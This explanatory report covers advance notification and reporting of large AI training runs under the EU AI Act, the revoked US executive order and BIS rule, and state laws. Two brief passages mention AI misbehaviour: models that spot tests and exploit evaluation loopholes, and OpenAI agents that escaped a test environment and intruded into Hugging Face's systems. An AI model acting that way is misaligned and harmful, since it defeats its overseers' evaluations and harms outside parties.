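# Advance notification and reporting of large AI training runs

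## What a training-run declaration is and what it is for

A training-run declaration is a formal statement by an AI developer or a state that it will carry out, or has carried out, an AI training run above a set amount of computation. A training run is a planned computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer may make the declaration before, during or after the run, to a national regulator, an international body or the public. The United States introduced such a duty by executive order in 2023 and later revoked it. The European Union has one in force, and researchers have proposed others, some as part of a future treaty between states that develop advanced AI.

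Much of the argument about declarations concerns what a developer knows about a model and when, which depends on how developers make one.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of such a model into stages that overlap in practice: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a usable system, deployment, and later updates.

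*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer starts to plan its computing infrastructure three to twelve months before training begins, then designs the model, and runs small experiments in the last weeks before training. Companies publish little about how they plan, so the estimate rests partly on economic reasoning and informal conversations with company staff.

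In these experiments, engineers train several small versions of the model with different amounts of computation and measure each version's prediction error, called the loss, on data it did not see in training. The loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as computation, data and parameters grow together. Before spending a fixed budget, engineers can extend this curve to estimate the loss of a much larger model and decide how to split the budget between a bigger model and more data.

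Pre-training is the first, general stage of training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. When its predictions are wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training changes the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on chosen examples of a particular kind of task; in reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Teams usually alternate between training and testing until the model does what they want. They then add the surrounding software and deploy the result internally, for the company's own use, or externally, for customers and the public.

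A developer has to commit to its main training run early. It cannot assemble tens of thousands of chips at short notice, because it must first build or rent the data centre and secure the power. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of the resources needed to build a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer also has good reason to settle the design beforehand, since a design fault discovered halfway through the run can waste weeks of computing capacity. Erben and colleagues place the final commitment of chips and configuration between a few days and two weeks before the start. By then the developer has a high-confidence estimate of how much computation the run will use, which is what makes it feasible to declare the run before training.

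However, the sequence is becoming less tidy. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. Erben and colleagues expect that some developers may move to continuous updating, with no single moment of commitment.

### Counting the computation

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP is the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A cluster of chips that sustains 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a million seconds, just under twelve days, performs 10²⁶ FLOP.

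A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a duty applies, for example 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the revoked American executive order. Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. The developer can estimate the FLOP in advance, and outsiders have some ways to check the figure afterwards. Large runs are also so expensive that a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies.

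Crossing a threshold does not show that a model is dangerous. The law-journal article treats the threshold as a filter that selects models for a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which has the same main title as the later study by Erben and colleagues, likewise argues that crossing the threshold should trigger notification and further scrutiny, such as model evaluations, and that the results should inform which precautions the developer has to take.

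### Four duties that people often confuse

Laws and proposals attach different duties to a compute threshold, and public debate tends to run them together.

| Duty | When it falls | What the developer must do | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notification | Before the run starts | State its plans | The run may go ahead without anyone's consent |
| Prior approval | Before the run starts | Apply, and wait for an answer | The run may not start until an authority agrees |
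| Post-run report | After the run ends | Give the actual computation, data and measured capabilities | None |
| Reporting at release | When the model reaches users | Publish or file a description of the model | None, and a model that stays inside the company may never trigger the duty |

American proposals illustrate the difference between the first two. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required developers of smaller models to register in advance and developers of larger ones to get a permit before training or deployment. A framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King combined notice of development with a licence before deployment. Under a rule like the senators', the government learns about the run early but can refuse permission only when the developer wants to deploy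 the model. Notification does not itself give the government the power to intervene, though it may still lead to intervention if the government has some other legal power to act on what it learns.

The European Union's documentation rules resemble a post-run report. Erben and colleagues explain that every provider of a general-purpose model must record the computation, time and energy used to train it, and must give regulators relevant information on request. Several recent American bills would require reporting at release. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a House bill that would require model cards, documents that describe a model and usually its test results. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic that would require public reports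 on new models.

### The purposes of a declaration

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) argues for advance notification. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, including before and during training where appropriate, and to share details they could not publish with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield asks what companies should disclose before a run to keep that promise, and what anyone would gain from the disclosure.

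The most obvious benefit of a declaration is early warning. Belfield points out that, until recently, governments first heard of a powerful new model when the company announced it in a blog post. Officials who learn this late have to improvise and may overreact. With earlier notice, they could prepare cyber defences and police responses, plan for effects on schools and jobs, and help protect the training run from espionage or sabotage. Governments also want some reassurance that nobody in their territory is secretly training a frontier model. Whether officials would act on a warning depends on their staff and legal powers.

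Advance notice helps government AI safety institutes and independent evaluators prepare to test a model. They need staff, tools and access to the model, and they can reserve these more easily if they know when training will end. Belfield suggests this could even shorten the evaluation. Preparation time has probably become more valuable since Belfield wrote. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers can miss a dangerous capability.

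A declaration before the run also puts the developer's expectations on record. Under scaling laws, the length of the run, the computation, the amount of data and the expected capability should be in some proportion to one another. If a company declares an enormous run but predicts a model with modest capabilities, the regulator has a reason to ask questions. A report after the run then lets the regulator compare the actual figures with the forecast and check whether outside evaluators got the time and support the company promised. Erben and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which developers use early test results to predict later ones and regulators may impose further requirements on those who predict badly.

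Such comparisons have to allow for honest error, because loss falls smoothly with scale but practical abilities do not always improve as smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. For many tasks, though, an all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A missed forecast is therefore weak evidence of concealment and better evidence that the developer did not fully understand what it was building, which a regulator would also want to know.

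Declarations serve a different purpose in treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how states could check an agreement not to carry out training runs above some limit. States would first report where their AI chips are, and inspectors would confirm it. Each data centre would then keep a register of what its chips had done, and inspectors would test the register, for instance by re-running part of the declared work on machines that both sides trust. Finally, inspectors would subtract the chip-hours they can account for from the total. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 9.9 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in practice, the missing 100,000 chip-hours could have supplied about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is far too little to break a limit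 of 10²⁵ FLOP at that site alone.

Without the register, inspectors would have no claims to test. But Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state, which could spread a forbidden run across many small sites, so in their setting a declaration is useful only to the extent that inspectors can check it. They also assume strong political will, and say that most of the methods they review need years of research before use.

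Notice at release may come too late for any of these purposes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) stated that the most capable model involved was a research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of reinforcement learning for its new research models to May and June. A duty to notify at release would never have covered that prototype. Under an advance notification rule that covered reinforcement-learning runs of that size, a regulator could have learned of the prototype weeks before the intrusion, although the notice alone would not have stopped the agents.

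### Objections

The first objection is that compute is a rough proxy for danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months, and finds that many techniques applied after pre-training improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. It adds that small specialised models, in biology or chemistry for example, can be dangerous at a tiny fraction of a frontier model's compute. A second objection is that notices reveal plans. Belfield accepts that expected dates and computation could give competitors insight into release dates and costs, and would send some details only to governments. A third objection is the burden on companies. Belfield replies that they already hold all this information and that the paperwork costs little compared with the run.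 That seems right about the paperwork, but it does not address the stronger objection that declaring a run exposes an honest developer's plans and invites scrutiny, which another developer can avoid by hiding its run. Unless someone can find undeclared runs, the duty may weigh most on the developers who least need watching.

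## Notifying the European Commission under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, companies that train the largest AI models for the European market have had to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The duty comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, through its AI Office. The Act defines a "provider" as a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

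Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act contain the notification rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets it. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Which models the duty covers

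The Act places some duties on providers of all general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and heavier duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, either because a model reaches so many users or because it could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

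A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the class if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

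The AI Act bases the duty to notify on a model's capabilities, but under the current guidelines a provider must notify only if it passes 10²⁵ FLOP or modifies another provider's systemic-risk model with so much computation that it becomes a provider itself. A provider whose unusually efficient model matched its best rivals at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore owe no notice. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission likewise expects no notice from providers below 10²⁵ FLOP unless it has designated their model. This makes the duty easy to apply, but as training methods improve, more capable models will fall below the threshold, and the Commission will have to find them without help from their providers.

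### From estimate to notice

Article 52(1), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second starting point is included because providers allocate computing resources in advance, according to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act.

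Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider estimates the model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission. If not, the provider has to keep monitoring the model's actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of its life, because later training by the same provider counts towards the same total.

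Suppose a provider expects to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and therefore does not notify the Commission. Some months later it decides to add a round of reinforcement learning that will take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two-week notification period starts when the provider knows the total will reach this level, even if the extra training has not begun.

Under the guidelines, a provider may use any estimation method that it believes to be accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. A provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore use as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold, and still be within the accepted margin. Any provider with an estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP has good reason to recheck it as the run proceeds.

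The notice is short. Under the guidelines, it should include the amount of compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10²⁵), and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Providers file the notice through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission uses to receive confidential documents. They do not have to wait for a reply before training the model. The two weeks run from the provider's knowledge, not from the start of training, so a notice can be on time even if the run has already begun.

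The basic notice is enough for an early warning. According to the recital on notification, it helps the AI Office anticipate new models and lets providers begin talking to the Office early. The recital adds that notification is especially important for models planned for open-source release, since safety measures are harder to impose once anyone can download the model. But a provider that does not contest its classification need not forecast the model's capabilities, so the basic notice does little to record the developer's expectations for later comparison.

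### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in the same notice that its model should not get the systemic-risk label. Article 52(2) allows this only "exceptionally", and the provider must supply the evidence. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the natural argument is that the model does not, or will not, match the most advanced models. The provider should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, data, training techniques and the tools it will use, so a provider that contests the label discloses far more than one that accepts it.

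The Commission then asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP and anything else that affects capability. It compares the model with "the most advanced models" at the time of the notification. As the leading developers improve their models, a provider whose model is just above the threshold should therefore find it easier to show that it lags behind, even if the threshold never changes.

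The Commission's position is that safeguards reduce the systemic risk a dangerous model presents but do not eliminate it, so a provider can count them towards its later duties but cannot use them to avoid classification. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments against classification, it must first send a draft decision and let the provider see the Commission's file and respond. It must also give reasons for whatever it decides.

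The guidelines attach different dates to the different outcomes:

| What happens | When the systemic-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| The provider notifies and does not contest | From the moment the model meets the capability condition, which the law presumes when its compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The provider contests and the Commission rejects its arguments | From the same moment, since contesting suspends nothing |
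| The provider contests and the Commission accepts its arguments | Until the provider learns of the acceptance |
| The provider fails to notify and the Commission designates the model | From the moment the model met the condition, even if the Commission finds out much later |
| The Commission designates a model for equivalent capabilities or impact | From the moment the provider learns of the designation |

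A training run that uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at constant speed over 100 days passes the threshold on day 20. A provider that notifies the Commission before the run starts therefore gives at least 20 days' notice, at a time when the heavier duties do not yet apply to the model.

A provider that contests its model's classification before training has to argue from forecasts, which may turn out wrong. To allow for this, the European Commission may consider evidence that the provider sends after the notice, and may set conditions for a later reassessment. Even after the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also reverse its decision if it was based on seriously incomplete or misleading information.

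### Failing to notify

If the Commission discovers that a provider has not notified it of a model above the threshold, it can designate the model and fine the provider. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Because the duties apply from the day the model met the condition, the provider may also be held responsible for any evaluations and incident reports it should already have produced.

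The harder part is discovering undeclared runs. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), which an employee who knows about an undeclared run could use. A separate channel lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain about its provider, but the Commission limits these complaints to breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so companies cannot use it to report a missing Article 52 notice.

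The AI Office can request the training records that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and compare the reported compute with the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. This may reveal models that providers failed to report, though it will catch careless providers more easily than dishonest ones. It may also miss open-source models, because their providers don't have to keep these records unless the model presents systemic risk. A provider that mistakenly places its open-source model below the threshold could therefore conclude that it doesn't have to notify the Commission or keep the records that would reveal the mistake.

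The Commission can also designate models that do not pass the threshold, using criteria listed in Annex XIII of the Act. The recital in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the relevant articles, mentions the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

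### Models that never reach the European market

The Act should be clearer about whether a company must notify the Commission of a very large model that it trains but never offers in the EU. Its wording mostly suggests that the company need not. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

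Taken literally, though, this would defeat early notice, because no model is on the market while its developer is still training it. Yet the Act lets the two weeks begin before training ends. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the draft and final guidelines and points out that the final ones explicitly contemplate notice before a model reaches the market. It adds that the Commission had promised to explain how the duties apply during development but offered no significant explanation.

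The most plausible way to reconcile the two is by the developer's intent. When the Commission's guidelines tell companies to notify models still in training or planning, they refer to models being developed "with a view to" placing them on the market. The recital also describes notice as a way to anticipate models coming to market, a purpose that doesn't apply to a model the developer plans to keep off it. On this reading, a developer with no plans to place a model on the EU market owes no notice. If it changes its mind after training, it presumably owes notice then, too late to give advance warning of the run.

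The Act can apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The European Commission treats internal use as placing the model on the market at least where the model is essential for providing a product or service to third parties in the EU, or where it affects the rights of people there. A company that uses an unreleased model to screen European job applicants would probably meet this test. A company that uses such a model to write code for a product sold in Europe might also meet it, depending on how much the product relies on the model. The exemption for models built and used solely for scientific research would not obviously cover either case.

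If OpenAI used the unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face intrusion only for research, it probably had no duty to notify the Commission about it. If the prototype came from the same pre-training run as a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, the guidelines would treat the two as one model, and a notice for the released version would cover both without necessarily revealing that the prototype existed.

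Foreign developers can also use contracts to avoid being treated as the provider. If a developer clearly and unequivocally rules out distribution and use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product for European customers anyway, the guidelines treat the second company as the provider. That company could notify the Commission only after the developer had finished training the model.

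### The first year without penalties

The duty to notify applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. It still wanted companies to comply during that year. In its guidelines, it told developers that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model for release after 2 August to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August 2025. The Commission could already classify and designate models during the year.

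Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission regards every version that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a later version with a new name may also fall under the 2027 deadline. An outsider who sees a major release in 2026 therefore cannot infer that its provider already had to notify the Commission.

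Outsiders cannot find out how many providers notified the Commission. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer about the change in August 2026, the Commission states that the AI Office had received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risk. The Office calls these dialogues its preferred first tool. The Commission does not give the number of notifications in that answer or in its July 2026 press release on enforcement.

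Most of the providers concerned have also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's other duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and reports that Meta has not signed. The code helps providers show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, but Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission whether or not they sign.

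### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, order risk-reduction measures, impose fines and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Civil-society groups urged it to act early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind a joint letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

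The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August in *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The later date may reflect a public post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She also confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) that the Commission was using its new powers for the first time.

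According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other concerned copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission did not name the recipients. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) explains that such requests are a preliminary step before possible formal investigations. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) stresses that the requests did not establish any breach.

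None of these accounts mentions a missing notification, but one indirectly suggests that the AI Office has sorted providers into classes. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The Office must have had some idea which providers these were. It may have learned this from notifications, though it could have learned much of it from the dialogues or from public estimates of training compute.

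The public has no such information. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets (European Commission, *Article 52*). As of October 2026, it does not appear to have published one. Its statements on the start of enforcement do not mention the list or announce that it has designated any model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when journalists asked in September which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, the Commission declined to answer, though its spokesman insisted on the same occasion that the Act was "fully enforced".

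Without the list, nobody outside the Commission can check whether the notification duty works. A short list might mean that few models qualify, that several providers successfully contested their classification, or that some never notified. Researchers could begin to distinguish these explanations by comparing the list with independent estimates of compute. Publishing only the model names would also reveal much less than publishing the notices themselves.

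The Commission does not appear to have changed the 10²⁵ threshold, which it can alter through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation), or its guidelines, which it can revise whenever experience or technology requires. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

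## Reporting rules in the United States and Asia

The United States began asking developers about planned training runs in January 2024, eighteen months before the EU's duty applied. It acted under an executive order, which the next president could end without Congress, and he did so on his first day in office. Three states have since passed laws with the same compute threshold, but none appears to require developers to announce a run before it starts.

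### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 survey

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2024).

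The White House wanted these companies to report any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected that training against sophisticated attackers. They also had to say who held each model's weights (the numerical values of its parameters) and submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

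Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power, whether or not they trained anything. A cluster of that size running at 40 per cent of its peak would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so officials could have used these reports to see where a reportable run could take place. Someone other than the developer would report a run in only one case. The order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with potential for malicious hacking.

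Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law gives the president some control over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information for studies of whether American industry can support that defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that conducts these studies, argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly build AI into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know which models were coming, how reliable they were and how well companies protected them.

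The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, called the order a significant overreach because earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible production and supply-chain crises. BIS probably had a stronger legal basis for asking who was training what, which resembles an ordinary industry survey, than for requesting test results on whether a model could replicate itself.

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* reported that the department would not say which companies had to comply and had also released the proposed rule for cloud providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later described the survey as a pilot.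 This appears to be the only time the federal government has compelled developers to report on their training runs, and the answers remain confidential.

BIS could learn mostly about companies' plans from the reporting requirement. The bureau said in 2024 that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above it in early 2025.

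### The proposed rule of September 2024

In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the survey with permanent quarterly reporting. The rule would have covered American companies, citizens and permanent residents, and anyone located in the United States, if they conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. They would have had to email BIS on four fixed dates each year.

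| Notice due | Quarter just ended | Plans to include |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | October to December | Up to 15 July |
| 15 April | January to March | Up to 15 October |
| 15 July | April to June | Up to 15 January |
| 15 October | July to September | Up to 15 April |

The notice only had to identify the activities. BIS would then send detailed questions on the same subjects as the executive order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them. If BIS only wanted clarification, the company would have seven days, though it could ask for more time. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters.

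The EU's two-week period starts when a provider learns that its model will pass the threshold. With fixed reporting dates, the delay would have depended on the calendar. Suppose a company decided on 20 April to start a 60-day run on 10 May. Its next notice would be due on 15 July, six days after the run ended, and its detailed answers could arrive in mid-August. Companies rarely decide on runs this large only three weeks ahead, so most runs would have appeared in an earlier notice, but the gap was still worth closing. In its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported strong reporting rules, suggested adding reports on significant unexpected developments and basing the filing frequency on how long large runs usually last.

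BIS also changed what counted towards the threshold, perhaps unintentionally. The executive order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whereas the proposed rule covered any training run above that figure. The rule defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave pre-training and fine-tuning as examples. If a company pre-trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later used 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the model's total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed the order's threshold. Whether it exceeded the rule's threshold depended on whether the two stages counted as one run, which BIS didn't explain. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, found the definition unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities.

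### What the commenters said

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

The trade associations thought this far too low. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, cited its members' experience of how complex the data were. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said each report would need work from the teams responsible for computing infrastructure, modelling, evaluation, customer forecasts and legal advice. CCIA added that BIS would have to review large amounts of information quickly. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted semi-annual ones. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30.

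None of the three offered an estimate of its own. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees to comply, a small expense compared with the cost of the run itself. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supported the rule, likewise called the costs minimal relative to those of developing large models.

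Less frequent filing would also have given the government much less warning. When companies report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, every possible starting date falls within two successive notices. If they did so only once a year, on 15 January, a run planned for September would not appear until the following January.

The industry's more technical complaints were harder to dismiss. SIIA pointed out that developers count training compute in different ways, so two companies could report different totals for identical runs. It recommended a common method that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already agreed on. Several groups asked whether a company had to keep describing a cluster it had already reported and was still operating. BIS had said that companies with no changes could just say so, but the wording of the rule did not make this clear. Commenters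 on both sides also objected to sending trade secrets by email.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) objected to compute as a measure of danger and proposed that BIS base the duty on performance. A performance-based duty would not have worked for planned runs. The comments also raised the concern that in open-source projects it may be unclear who owns or possesses the weights. Somebody has to control the cluster used for a 10²⁶ run, so BIS could at least have identified who should declare it. Reporting who possesses the weights would have been much harder once anyone could download them.

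Some supporters thought the rule relied too heavily on companies' self-reporting. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*, a submission from the Future of Life Institute, asked for a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* similarly recommended a voluntary channel for individual staff and third parties. Either channel might have revealed an undeclared training run.

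### Revocation

Comments closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reports that this immediately halted work on the order's requirements for developers. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to revise or rescind policies that stemmed from the old order, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

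BIS never issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists the text as proposed, and BIS does not appear to have withdrawn it formally. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have made the reporting requirement much harder to undo.

### State laws

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later. A safety framework is a company's written account of how it assesses and limits the risks of its models.

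| What the developer reports | State | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | New York (registration), Illinois (disclosure statement) | By 1 January 2027 |
| Its safety framework | All three | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027, Illinois from January 2028 |
| The results of an independent audit | Illinois | Every year from 2028 |
| A new model | California and New York; Illinois modelled its law on California's | At release |
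| A serious safety incident | All three | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the others; within 24 hours for some imminent dangers in California and Illinois |
| A planned training run | None | Never |

The three laws use compute to decide which developers they cover. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* gives California's threshold as 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning, which avoids the problem of splitting a model's training into several runs. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. The law does not require notice at that point, although the legislature could easily have included such a requirement.

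A different provision of SB 53 comes closest to covering unreleased models. It requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The state could learn about a dangerous model this way before its release, but only after the developer has trained it and assessed the risk.

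The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislature originally set the threshold at $100 million in compute spending. When Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's. Revenue is easier for a state to check than compute spending, but a well-funded start-up could spend a billion dollars on a training run before selling anything and still not count as large.

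New York has opened an online portal where large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that a new state office will oversee the developers and that a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their safety frameworks. Registration gives the office a list of companies to question but no information about what they are training, so officials who want to know about a run will have to ask.

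The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Carahsoft, a government contractor, gives the same limits for Illinois. The EU's maximum fine for failing to notify, by contrast, rises with a company's turnover.

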